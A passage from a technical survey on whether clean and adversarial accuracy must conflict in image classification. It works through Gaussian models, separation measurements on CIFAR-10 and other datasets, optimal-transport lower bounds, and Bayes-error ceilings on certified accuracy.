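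The researchers attacked the models repeatedly during fine-tuning, as often as every 50 steps at the start. On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 classes, clean accuracy under four of the strategies climbed to about 90% within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on attacked images rose to about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10%. The early rise is expected, because a model that can't yet classify clean images can't classify attacked ones either. The later fall reflects the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, which the researchers found with all seven strategies. Stopping fine-tuning early would keep some robustness but sacrifice some clean accuracy.

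No strategy gave the best compromise between clean and robust accuracy on every dataset. For each strategy, Li and colleagues took the best combinations of the two accuracies reached during training and measured the area under the resulting curve. BitFit, which updates only the constant offsets in each layer, did best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with an area over 75% above the average. Compacter, which inserts small trainable modules between the existing layers, did better on Caltech-256 and on CUB-200, a dataset of bird species, with areas 57.5% and 34.6% above average.

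These numbers aren't comparable with those from adversarial training, because the radius was 1/255, an eighth of the usual one for CIFAR-10, and the attack was 15 steps of projected gradient descent, which is weaker than AutoAttack. Even against this weak attack, the Caltech-256 models ended up failing on about nine images in ten. Accuracy on DomainNet's unfamiliar styles, by contrast, rose and fell with ordinary accuracy, so the robustness lost in fine-tuning is specific to adversarial changes. Li and colleagues suspect that the models come to depend on many features of the new data that each predict the label weakly and that an adversary can easily reverse. They take this idea from Tsipras and colleagues.

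## Can the data distribution itself force a choice between the two accuracies?

Some data distributions force a choice between clean and robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues constructed one from many features that each predict the label weakly, and Dobriban and colleagues constructed another from two classes of unequal size. In both, the conflict remains even if the classifier can be any function and its designer knows the distribution exactly, so neither more data nor a larger network would help.

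### One strong feature and many weak ones

In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature $x_1$ and $d$ weak features. The strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each weak feature follows a Gaussian distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of any single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01. Its mean is three standard deviations from zero, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. In general, averaging the weak features gives a clean accuracy of $\Phi(\eta\sqrt d)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. Any $\eta \ge 3/\sqrt d$ therefore gives more than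 99% clean accuracy.

An adversary who can change every feature by up to $2\eta$, here 0.06, can subtract $2\eta y$ from each weak feature, which moves its mean from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. Each change is small compared with the feature's standard deviation of 1, but all the changes are in the same direction, so the average moves by six of its standard deviations. Averaging now gives the wrong label 99.87% of the time. No other way of using the weak features would help, because they now have exactly the distribution they have in the other class. The strong feature is $+1$ or $-1$, too far from zero for the adversary to change its sign. A classifier that uses only this sign therefore has clean and robust accuracy both equal to $p$.

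Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier faces this conflict. For $p \ge 1/2$ and an ℓ∞ adversary with $\varepsilon \ge 2\eta$,

$$\text{clean accuracy} \ge 1-\delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ now stands for an error rate, not a perturbation.

To prove this, it is enough to bound the accuracy against the adversary just described, which always makes the weak features look like those of the other class. Let $a$ be the probability that the classifier predicts the other label when the strong and weak features indicate the same one, and let $b$ be the probability that it predicts the strong feature's label when they indicate different labels.

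On clean inputs, the weak features always come from the right class. With probability $p$ the strong feature is right too, and the classifier errs only by contradicting both. With probability $1-p$ the strong feature is wrong, and the classifier errs by siding with it. Hence

$$\text{clean error} = pa + (1-p)b \le \delta.$$

Under attack, the weak features always point to the wrong class. With probability $p$, the strong feature points to the right class, and the classifier is correct only if it follows the strong feature. With probability $1-p$, the strong feature is wrong too, and the classifier is correct only if it predicts the opposite of what both indicate. Its accuracy under attack is therefore $pb + (1-p)a$. Multiplying the clean error by $p/(1-p)$ gives $pb + \frac{p^2}{1-p}a$, which is at least as large as the accuracy under attack because $p \ge 1/2$, and this proves the bound.

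The key quantity is $b$. A classifier can raise its clean accuracy above $p$ only by predicting against the strong feature when the weak features indicate a different label. The adversary can make almost any input look like such a case.

With $p = 0.95$, the factor $p/(1-p)$ is 19. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% can have at most 19%. Plain averaging has 99.87% clean accuracy and the Bayes classifier has at least that, so the Bayes classifier's robust accuracy is below 3%. At 95% clean accuracy the bound is also 95%, and the classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

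The conflict depends heavily on the radius $\varepsilon$. With the numbers above, a rule that follows the strong feature unless the average of the weak ones points the other way by more than 0.015 has a clean accuracy of 99.7%. Its robust accuracy is 89% at $\varepsilon = \eta$ but about 6% at $\varepsilon = 2\eta$, almost exactly the theorem's limit. A trade-off this severe requires a radius large enough to shift the weak features of one class all the way onto those of the other.

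A second theorem covers the training of support vector machines, a standard kind of linear classifier. With slightly stronger weak features ($\eta \ge 4/\sqrt d$) and $p \le 0.975$, ordinary training gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives $p$ on both. In this model, adversarial training finds the most robust classifier possible, so the lost clean accuracy is not a defect of the training method.

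Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers that tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training put none on pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on the well-correlated pixels alone also gave a robust classifier, and adding more pixels raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robustness. These results support the account of how linear classifiers use features, but they don't show that handwritten digits force every classifier to choose between the two accuracies. Neural networks trained with TRADES lost very little clean accuracy on these digits.

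### Two Gaussian classes of unequal size

The construction by Dobriban and colleagues has no special features. Inputs of the positive class scatter around a mean $\mu$ and inputs of the negative class around $-\mu$, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. The positive class makes up a share $\pi$ of all inputs. Write $q = \ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$, which is zero for equal classes and grows as the positive class gets rarer. The Bayes classifier is $\text{sign}(x^\top\mu - q/2)$. Against an ℓ2 adversary with $\varepsilon < \|\mu\|_2$, the classifier with the lowest robust error is

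$$f^*(x) = \text{sign}\Big(x^\top\mu\,\Big(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\mu\|_2}\Big) - \frac q2\Big).$$

Both rules depend only on the input's position along the line through the two means. The threshold for answering "positive", measured from the midpoint between the means, moves from $q/(2\|\mu\|_2)$ to $q/(2(\|\mu\|_2-\varepsilon))$.

The proof that this simple rule beats every neural network relies on a fact about Gaussian distributions. Among all regions of equal probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability when each region grows by $\varepsilon$ on every side.

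For every classifier, there is a threshold rule that is at least as good on both clean error and robust error. The classifier's errors on the positive class come from the region where it answers "negative". The proof replaces that region with a half-space that has the same probability under the positive class and a boundary perpendicular to $\mu$. It likewise replaces the region where the classifier answers "positive" with a half-space facing the opposite way, this time matching the probability under the negative class. These replacements leave the clean error unchanged and can't increase the robust error. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on the best test between two distributions, the two half-spaces meet or overlap, so the new classifier has an answer everywhere. Trimming any overlap only removes errors.

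Only the threshold remains to be chosen. The adversary does the most damage by pushing the input straight towards the threshold by $\varepsilon$, which has the same effect as moving each class mean $\varepsilon$ closer to the midpoint. The best robust threshold is therefore the best ordinary threshold for two classes whose means lie $\|\mu\|_2 - \varepsilon$ from the midpoint.

Dobriban and colleagues illustrate this with a mean of length 1, a positive class that makes up 20% of inputs, and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Then $q = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$, and the threshold moves from 0.69 to 1.39. For a threshold $c$, the two errors are

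$$R_{\text{clean}} = 0.2\,\Phi(c-1) + 0.8\,\Phi(-c-1), \qquad R_{\text{rob}} = 0.2\,\Phi(c-0.5) + 0.8\,\Phi(-c-0.5).$$

The table evaluates them at both thresholds and at one in between, and splits each error by class.

| Rule | Clean error | Robust error | Minority class: clean / robust error | Majority class: clean / robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.69 (Bayes classifier) | 11.2% | 20.8% | 37.9% / 57.7% | 4.5% / 11.6% |
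| Threshold 1.00 | 11.8% | 19.2% | 50.0% / 69.1% | 2.3% / 6.7% |
| Threshold 1.39 (lowest robust error) | 13.7% | 18.6% | 65.0% / 81.2% | 0.9% / 3.0% |
| Always answer "majority" | 20.0% | 20.0% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |

Because threshold rules match or beat every other classifier on both errors at once, the thresholds from 0.69 to 1.39 give all the best attainable pairs of clean and robust error. Raising the threshold from 0.69 to 1.00 lowers robust error by 1.7 points and raises clean error by only 0.6. Raising it further to 1.39 lowers robust error by only another 0.6 points and raises clean error by 1.9.

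Under attack, the Bayes classifier does worse than the constant rule in the last row, which ignores its input, and even the best robust rule beats that constant rule by only 1.4 points. It does so largely by sacrificing accuracy on the minority class, mislabelling 65% of that class's inputs before any attack. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) similarly proves, for a related Gaussian model, that the rare class's clean and robust errors both grow with the ratio of class sizes, and that adversarial training leaves that class less robust than ordinary training does. In the table, the minority class's robust error rises from 57.7% under the Bayes classifier to 81.2% under the best robust rule.

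The threshold moves because the adversary makes the classes harder to tell apart, so the classifier needs stronger evidence to choose the rarer one. At position $t$ on the line, an input is $e^{2\|\mu\|t}$ times as probable under the positive class as under the negative. This ratio must reach 4 to outweigh a four-to-one majority. It reaches 4 at $t = 0.69$ when the means are at distance 1 from the midpoint, and at $t = 1.39$ when the adversary has in effect moved them to distance 0.5.

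### Classes of equal size

When the two classes are the same size, moving both means equally towards their midpoint leaves the midpoint unchanged, so the same threshold, zero, minimises both clean and robust error. Robustness is still hard to achieve. With a mean of length 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the lowest possible clean error is 15.9% and the lowest possible robust error is 30.9%. But the same classifier achieves both, so there is no trade-off. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so unequal class sizes can't explain the losses of clean accuracy measured on it.

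Even a slight imbalance in class sizes can bring the conflict back. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) studies how the clean error of the best robust classifier varies with class sizes. The Bayes classifier's error is highest when the classes are equal in size, because it can't then reduce its error by favoring the more common class. For the best robust classifier, a small imbalance can instead raise the clean error. With one feature, means at $\pm 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.7$, going from an even split to 60:40 lowers the Bayes classifier's clean error from 15.9% to 15.4% but raises that of the best robust classifier from 15.9% to 17.7%.

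Under ℓ∞ the conflict can arise even when the classes are balanced, because the adversary affects the best direction for the weight vector as well as the threshold. When the features are independent and have equal variance, the Bayes classifier weights each feature by its mean $\mu_i$. Dobriban and colleagues show that the best robust linear classifier shrinks each of these weights by $\varepsilon$ in magnitude and sets those smaller than $\varepsilon$ to zero, so it ignores any feature whose class means the adversary can push together.

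Suppose one feature has mean 1 and a hundred others have mean 0.2, and let $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The Bayes classifier uses all 101 features and has a clean error of 1.3% but a robust error of 36.0%. The best robust classifier uses only the strong feature and has a clean error of 15.9% and a robust error of 21.2%. This is the trade-off Tsipras and colleagues described, in a purely Gaussian model. An ℓ2 adversary would cause no trade-off on the same data.

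Dobriban and colleagues prove their ℓ∞ result only for linear classifiers, except when just one coordinate of the mean is nonzero. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues adapt a short argument from earlier work to cover every classifier. The adversary can shift all positive inputs by one fixed vector within its limits and all negative inputs by the opposite vector, which produces another pair of Gaussian classes with closer means. Since this is only one possible attack, no classifier's robust error on the original data can be below the lowest clean error on the shifted data. When the adversary chooses the vector that makes the classes hardest to separate, the best linear robust classifier's robust error equals this bound. The argument also works for unequal classes.

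Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues also worked out when clean and robust accuracy do not conflict for equal classes under ℓ∞. With independent features, every nonzero coordinate of the mean must have the same absolute value, which must be at least $\varepsilon$ if the variances are positive and the task is not trivial. Subtracting $\varepsilon$ then shortens the weight vector without changing its direction. They call such symmetry "unimaginable to hold in practice". But they prove that for a small enough radius, the loss of clean accuracy grows only as $\varepsilon^2$, and suggest that it may often be negligible.

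Whether the loss of clean accuracy is negligible depends on how large $\varepsilon$ is relative to the useful features. In the example with 101 features, the best robust classifier's clean error is only 0.04 points above the minimum at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 0.3 points above it at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the weak features become useless to the robust classifier and the gap grows to 14.6 points. The $\varepsilon^2$ bound no longer applies there, so it doesn't show that the loss must be small on photographs, where nobody knows how much of the useful information lies in features that a change of 8/255 can reverse.

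The difference in direction remains even with unlimited training data. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves this for simplified transformers that learn to classify from labelled examples supplied with each input. Except in one special case, the adversarially trained model's clean error stays a fixed amount above the lowest possible as the data grow without limit, because its weights point in a different direction from those of the Bayes classifier.

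### Why the best robust rule may drop a class

With three classes, the most robust classifier may never predict one of them. Dobriban and colleagues place three Gaussian classes along a line. A natural classifier assigns an interval in the middle to the middle class and everything beyond it to the outer classes. If the interval is narrower than $2\varepsilon$, every point in it lies within $\varepsilon$ of an outer class's region, so every input from the middle class counts as a robust error. The interval also shrinks the regions of the outer classes, so removing it and assigning the whole line to those two classes increases robust accuracy.

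For example, let the means be at −1, 0 and 1, with 28% of inputs in the middle class and 36% in each outer class, and let $\varepsilon = 0.4$. The Bayes classifier predicts the middle class between −0.25 and 0.25. Its clean error is 38.8% and its robust error is 54.1%. Never predicting the middle class raises the clean error to 39.4% and lowers the robust error to 47.7%. The clean error rises only slightly because the classes overlap so much that the Bayes classifier already mislabels most of the middle class.

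As the middle class becomes more common, the best robust rule changes abruptly. With the same means and radius, the change occurs at a middle share of about 42%, according to the formulas of Dobriban and colleagues. Just below this share, the best interval rule never predicts the middle class, even though it is the most common of the three. Just above it, the rule predicts the middle class everywhere between about −2.3 and 2.3, so it misclassifies most points from the outer classes. Both rules have a robust error of about 58% at the switch. The Bayes classifier doesn't jump this way, since its middle interval can widen gradually from zero.

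These formulas give the best interval rule. Dobriban and colleagues prove that this rule also beats every other classifier when the middle class is rare enough. At this radius, that means a share of up to about 29%, which includes the 28% example. For larger shares, they prove this only against classifiers that either never predict the middle class or keep the two outer regions more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, and they conjecture that it holds against all classifiers.

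### Classes that overlap once enlarged

In all these models, an adversary can make some inputs of different classes identical. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) uses this fact to derive an exact formula for the lowest possible robust error when two classes are equally common. If the perturbation sets of two inputs from different classes share a point, the adversary can move both inputs there. The classifier must give that point a single label, so it gets at least one of the two inputs wrong. If a share $m$ of each class can be paired off in this way, the robust error is at least $m/2$. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, some classifier achieves this bound for the largest possible $m$.

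In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, a radius of $\eta$ is enough for the adversary to give the weak features the same distribution in both classes, so that only the strong feature distinguishes the classes. With $p = 0.95$, the adversary can pair 5% of each class among inputs with $x_1 = +1$ and another 5% among those with $x_1 = -1$. So $m$ is 10% and the lowest possible robust error is 5%, which the classifier based on the strong feature achieves.

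Overlap of this kind is necessary for a conflict but not sufficient. The equal Gaussian classes under ℓ2, with a mean of length 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, have an $m$ of about 62%, yet one classifier minimises both errors. A conflict also requires the best boundary for the enlarged classes to differ from the best one for the original classes. The two differ when unequal class sizes move the threshold, when weak features under ℓ∞ rotate the boundary, or when a third class removes a region.

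*A Fundamental Accuracy–Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification* (Bahmani, 2024) gives a condition that doesn't depend on Gaussian data. For any classifier, the sum of clean and robust error is at least the share of inputs whose predicted label can change within the perturbation ball. If every classifier with nearly the lowest clean error has many such inputs, a robust classifier must have lower clean accuracy. Bahmani warns against generalising from the usual models, because most of them have a simple, often linear, classifier that is nearly optimal.

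Other Gaussian models support that warning. Javanmard and Mehrabi showed that the trade-off can fade when a few hidden variables determine all the coordinates of an input, as *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) recounts. According to Bahmani, their condition is that, as the number of coordinates grows, the hidden variables must influence the input strongly enough to outweigh the adversary's total budget. The boundary error of the Bayes classifier then tends to zero, even with unequal classes.

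If inputs of different classes always lie more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, the two accuracies do not conflict, because the adversary cannot move two inputs from different classes to the same point. Some classifier then has zero robust error, and therefore zero clean error. Whether real photographs are separated this way depends on the datasets and cannot be determined from either construction.

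## When does a classifier exist that is both accurate and robust?

Clean and robust accuracy need not conflict if inputs of different classes always lie more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured these distances in four image datasets and found that nearly all of them exceed $2\varepsilon$. They concluded that the trade-off in trained networks comes from the training methods rather than the images. The mathematics is correct, but it is doubtful that the separation measured in a dataset extends to all the images its classes could produce.

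### A classifier that compares distances

Yang and colleagues call a data distribution r-separated if any two inputs from different classes lie at least $2r$ apart. The classifier gives $x$ the label of the class $i$ with the smallest $\text{dist}(x, \mathcal{X}_i)$, the distance from $x$ to the nearest input that can occur in class $i$.

Suppose an adversary moves an input $x$ of class $y$ to a point $x'$ less than $r$ away. Since $x$ itself belongs to class $y$,

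$$\text{dist}(x', \mathcal{X}_y) \le \|x'-x\| < r.$$

For any other class $j$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\text{dist}(x', \mathcal{X}_j) \ge \text{dist}(x, \mathcal{X}_j) - \|x'-x\| > 2r - r = r.$$

Class $y$ is still the nearest, so the label is still correct. This holds for every input, so clean and robust accuracy are both 100% at any radius below $r$. (At exactly $r$, the adversary may reach a point midway between two classes, where the distances tie.)

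The classifier's scores also change gradually, so robustness doesn't require a function that varies sharply. Yang and colleagues divide each distance by $r$, so the function has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/r$, meaning its output changes by at most $1/r$ times the change in its input.

To see whether real images meet the condition, they searched each dataset for the closest pair of images with different labels, using the ℓ∞ distance. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes. For the last column, they assigned the labels at random as a check.

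| Dataset | Radius ε | 2ε | Closest pair, training images | Closest pair, test to training | Closest pair, training images with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

These are distances between images, so they should be compared with $2\varepsilon$. For CIFAR-10, the smallest distance of 0.212 gives $r = 0.106$, more than three times the usual radius of 0.031. SVHN has the smallest separation, with $r = 0.047$. The radius used for Restricted ImageNet is only about a third of the customary 4/255, but its images are far enough apart for 4/255 too.

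Yang and colleagues use these figures to reject the model of Tsipras and colleagues as a guide to image classification. In that model, one strong feature and many weak ones force a choice between the two accuracies. Its distribution isn't separated for any $r$, because the strong feature sometimes has the wrong sign and the weak features, being Gaussian, can take any value. Inputs of the two classes can therefore be arbitrarily close together. The theorem also applies only when the adversary can shift the average of one class onto that of the other, whereas the usual radii for images are well below the measured separation.

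### From a sample to a distribution

The measurements can't support that rejection, because a sample from the model of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. If the model has 10,000 weak features with means of $\pm 0.03$, two inputs from different classes differ in each weak feature by a Gaussian amount with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Their ℓ∞ distance is at least the largest of these differences. In a sample of 50,000 inputs, the closest pair from different classes would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, which is more than thirty times the $2\varepsilon$ of 0.12 for a radius of 0.06. Yet on this distribution, very high clean accuracy rules out high robust accuracy at that radius.

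Yang and colleagues note that shuffling the labels brings the closest pairs of differently labeled images nearer together, which suggests that the true classes occupy different regions. But on MNIST and CIFAR-10, these pairs stay more than $2\varepsilon$ apart even after shuffling. The distance-comparing classifier would therefore be perfectly accurate and robust on the shuffled training set, although no classifier could label more than 10% of new images correctly if their labels were random too. Separation at these radii must therefore depend a good deal on how sparse the data are, since CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

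Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns everything a distribution can produce, but they measured only collected images. They argue instead that close pairs, if they exist, are too rare to appear in the test sets, so high accuracy and robustness on those sets should be possible. To support this, they trained networks with the test images included. The resulting networks had 100.00% clean accuracy and 99.99% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, 100.00% and 99.90% on SVHN, and 99.99% and 99.98% on MNIST. An ordinary network architecture can therefore represent a classifier that is accurate and robust on these images, but the experiment doesn't show whether the same is true for new images.

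The proof that a classifier exists also doesn't provide a way to find it. The classifier in the proof uses the distance to every input a class could produce. If it can use only the distances to training images, it becomes the nearest-neighbour rule, which labels a new image correctly only if the closest training image belongs to the right class. Separation doesn't ensure this. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ∞ distance from a training image to the nearest one with a different label is 0.479 with the true labels and 0.476 with random ones, so the nearest image seems to carry little information about the class.

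The table also leaves out a few images. In SVHN, one training image appears twice, once with the label 1 and once with the label 5, and another is clearly mislabelled. Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 training images to reach a smallest distance of 0.094. In Restricted ImageNet, they set aside two very noisy images and three photographs that each appear twice, once labelled as a cat and once as a dog. With the duplicates included, the smallest distance in both datasets is zero and the theorem doesn't apply. Yet the three duplicated photographs force a classifier to make only three errors among 257,748 training images. Since a single bad pair breaks r-separation, a more useful measure would count the errors that close pairs make unavoidable.

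### The lowest possible robust error

No classifier can be robustly correct on two inputs of different classes within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, because the adversary can make them identical. As Bhagoji and colleagues showed for two equally common classes, the lowest possible robust error is half the largest share of each class that can be paired off in this way. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, gave a simpler proof and this formula:

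$$R^*_{\text{rob}} = \tfrac12\big[1 - D_\varepsilon\big], \qquad D_\varepsilon = \min_\pi \Pr_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\big[\|x-x'\| > 2\varepsilon\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is a way of pairing all the inputs of one class with all those of the other, and $D_\varepsilon$ is the smallest fraction of pairs, over all such pairings, whose members are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. Finding the pairing that minimizes this fraction is an optimal-transport problem. At $\varepsilon = 0$, only pairs of identical inputs are close enough, and the formula gives the clean error of the Bayes classifier. If some pairing puts the members of every pair within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, the lowest robust error is ½, the same as guessing. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also uses optimal transport to derive formulas for the lowest error under attack.

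For example, suppose $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and each input is a single number. Class A has points at 0, 3, 6 and 9, and class B has points at 0.8, 3.3, 12 and 15. The only points from opposite classes within $2\varepsilon = 1$ of each other are 0 and 0.8, and 3 and 3.3. Every classifier makes at least one robust error on each pair, and the pairs share no point, so it makes at least two robust errors out of eight. The formula gives the same minimum. Half of each class can be paired within this distance and half is left unpaired, so $D_\varepsilon = 1/2$ and the lowest robust error is $\frac12(1-\frac12) = 2/8$.

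The same example shows when these errors also reduce clean accuracy. One classifier predicts A within 0.5 of any class A point and B everywhere else. A second classifier is the same except that it switches from A to B at 3.15, between the points at 3 and 3.3.

| Classifier | Clean errors | Robust errors |
|---|---|---|
| Answers A throughout the ball around 3 | 1 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Switches to B at 3.15 | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

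The pair at 0 and 0.8 does not force a classifier to give up clean accuracy. The ball around 0 ends at 0.5, so a classifier can answer A throughout that ball and still label the unperturbed point at 0.8 correctly. The points at 3 and 3.3 lie inside each other's balls, so a classifier that labels both correctly is robust at neither. In any finite sample, clean and robust accuracy conflict only if some pair from different classes lies within $\varepsilon$. A robust error becomes unavoidable at twice that distance, $2\varepsilon$.

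The bound depends on the largest number of close pairs that share no member, rather than on the total number of close pairs. For example, a cat photograph within $2\varepsilon$ of a hundred dog photographs is part of a hundred close pairs, but a classifier can accept an error on that one photograph and get all the dogs right. By the König–Egerváry theorem, a standard result about matching, the largest number of pairs that share no member equals the smallest number of inputs whose removal leaves no close pairs. Some classifier therefore reaches the bound by accepting errors on only those inputs. To calculate the bound for a dataset, Bhagoji and colleagues measured the distance between every two images of different classes, selected the pairs at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, and ran a standard matching algorithm on them.

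With more than two classes, knowing which pairs of images can be perturbed to the same point is not enough to determine the best robust accuracy. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, consider three equally likely images from three classes, each within $2\varepsilon$ of the other two, so that every two of the $\varepsilon$-balls around them overlap. If all three balls share a point, the adversary can move every image there, and the best robust accuracy is 1/3. If the balls overlap only two at a time, a classifier that tosses a coin between the two possible classes in each overlap is right half the time, but a deterministic classifier still has a robust accuracy of at most 1/3.

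Dai and colleagues turn this into a linear program, a type of optimisation problem with efficient general methods. For each image $v$ with probability $p_v$, let $q_v$ be the probability that the classifier labels it correctly under the worst attack. The best robust accuracy is then

$$\max_q \sum_v p_v q_v \quad \text{such that } q_v \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_{v \in S} q_v \le 1$$

for every set $S$ of images that belong to different classes and whose balls share a point. With two classes, this gives the same answer as matching, and a classifier with fixed answers attains it. With three or more, finding the best classifier with fixed answers is NP-hard, and even the linear program becomes too large for all ten classes of CIFAR-10. Dai and colleagues therefore bounded the optimum from both sides, for instance by ignoring overlaps of more than two, three or four balls. This lost little at small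 radii. At an ℓ2 radius of 3, they found 3 million triple and 10 million fourfold overlaps among the CIFAR-10 training images, and including them didn't change the bound.

### Bounds for image datasets

At the usual radii, the lowest possible robust error on these datasets is zero.

| Source | Images | Norm | Radii at which the bound is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagoji and colleagues | CIFAR-10, classes 3 and 7 | ℓ∞ | up to about 0.2 |
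| Pydi and Jog | CIFAR-10, classes 3 and 5 | ℓ∞ | up to 40/255, or about 0.16 |
| Dai and colleagues | CIFAR-10, all ten classes | ℓ2 | 1.0 and 2.0 |
| Dai and colleagues | MNIST, all ten classes | ℓ2 | 1.52 and 2.0 |

The CIFAR-10 radii in the table are all at least twice the usual ones. The bound must eventually rise as the radius grows, because at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 the adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

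Trained networks do far worse than these bounds. Dai and colleagues used TRADES, the variant of adversarial training with an adjustable weight, on 1,000 images each of planes, birds and ships. At a radius where the lowest possible error was close to zero, the network's error under attack was about 60%, little better than the 67% error from always giving the same answer. Larger networks reduced the error slightly at small radii but not at large ones. The best certified networks on a leaderboard of the time had errors of 60% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 and 80% at 2.0.

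Dai and colleagues take the gap as a sign that training methods can improve a great deal, but it overstates the room for improvement on new images. The best classifier for a sample can fit chance features of that sample, so the lowest error on a sample is, on average, no higher than the lowest error on the distribution and may be much lower. A bound well above zero would therefore be evidence of a real limit, while a bound of zero leaves open whether there is one. Yang and colleagues cite the zero bounds as further support for their view, but these bounds come from the same kind of data as their own measurements and have the same weakness.

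Pydi and Jog also warn that the bound for the true distribution may not be zero. They explored this by replacing every image with a cloud of Gaussian noise centred on it, since many people train networks on noisy copies of images. With enough noise, the lowest robust error for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 3 rose from zero to at least 25%. But the noise was extreme. Its standard deviation in each coordinate was half the average distance between images of the two classes, so over 3,072 coordinates a typical noise vector was about 28 times as long as that distance. The result proves little about photographs, but it shows that the bound depends strongly on what one assumes about the space between the images in the dataset.

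### Uncertain labels

A different assumption about that space leads to a much lower ceiling. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, estimate that no classifier can have a certified accuracy above 67.49% on CIFAR-10. They note that the best certified accuracy at a radius of 2/255 rose only from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, as one would expect near a ceiling.

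Zhang and Sun start from the observation that a photograph may not determine its label. For example, a picture that looks like a cat could show a dog from behind. Even the Bayes classifier then has some clean error, called the Bayes error, which no classifier can avoid. Zhang and Sun argue that requiring robustness increases this error because it effectively blurs the data by spreading each input's label over the ball around it, so that labels conflict near a class boundary. They prove that blurring can never reduce the Bayes error. An adversary may move an input to a random point in its ball, so the Bayes error of the blurred data is a lower bound on robust error. But if labels are certain and the classes lie more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, the blurred classes don't overlap and this bound is zero.

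The ceiling also depends on a stricter definition of robustness. The usual definition requires the prediction to match the input's own label throughout the ball. Zhang and Sun also require it to be correct for every other labelled input that could occur there. An input with an uncertain label can never meet this definition, because it can occur with two labels and the classifier gives it only one. They conclude that the robust error is at least the share of inputs whose label is uncertain to any degree.

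The stricter definition of robust accuracy counts any doubt about an input's label as a complete failure. Suppose every photograph has a 1% chance of carrying the wrong label and the classes are otherwise far apart. A classifier that always gives the more likely label then has a clean accuracy of 99%. Its robust accuracy is also 99% under the usual definition, but zero under the stricter one. Zhang and Sun acknowledge that published certified accuracies use the usual definition and can exceed the limit derived from the stricter one. They offer a separate formula for the usual definition, but it also requires knowing how the classes are distributed.

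Zhang and Sun estimate these distributions by kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump of probability around each image and adds up the bumps for each class. Bumps from different classes can overlap even where the images are far apart, and wider bumps overlap more. This assumed overlap accounts for the difference between the 67.49% ceiling and the zero bounds. Bhagoji and colleagues, Pydi and Jog in their main calculation, and Dai and colleagues all put the whole probability on the collected images and treat each image's label as certain, which leaves no probability between the images where classes could overlap.

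*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) extends the argument to classifiers that may be wrong on a small share of each ball. The best rule picks the label that is most probable over the ball as a whole. Its error is still at least the Bayes error for full robustness over a much smaller ball.

Uncertain labels alone can't account for a ceiling of 67.49%. An ordinary network has reached 99.50% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so under the usual definition uncertain labels can lower the ceiling by only about half a percentage point. The rest of the reduction must come from the stricter definition or from overlap between the estimated classes, and no one has found such overlap among the actual images. The most robust network on RobustBench is 73.71% accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255, four times the radius of the certified results. If the ceiling held under the usual definition,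 AutoAttack would have to be missing successful perturbations for more than 6% of the test images. That network is conventional, and on networks of its kind other strong attacks give almost the same accuracy as AutoAttack.

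## Is the trade-off caused by models that are too simple?

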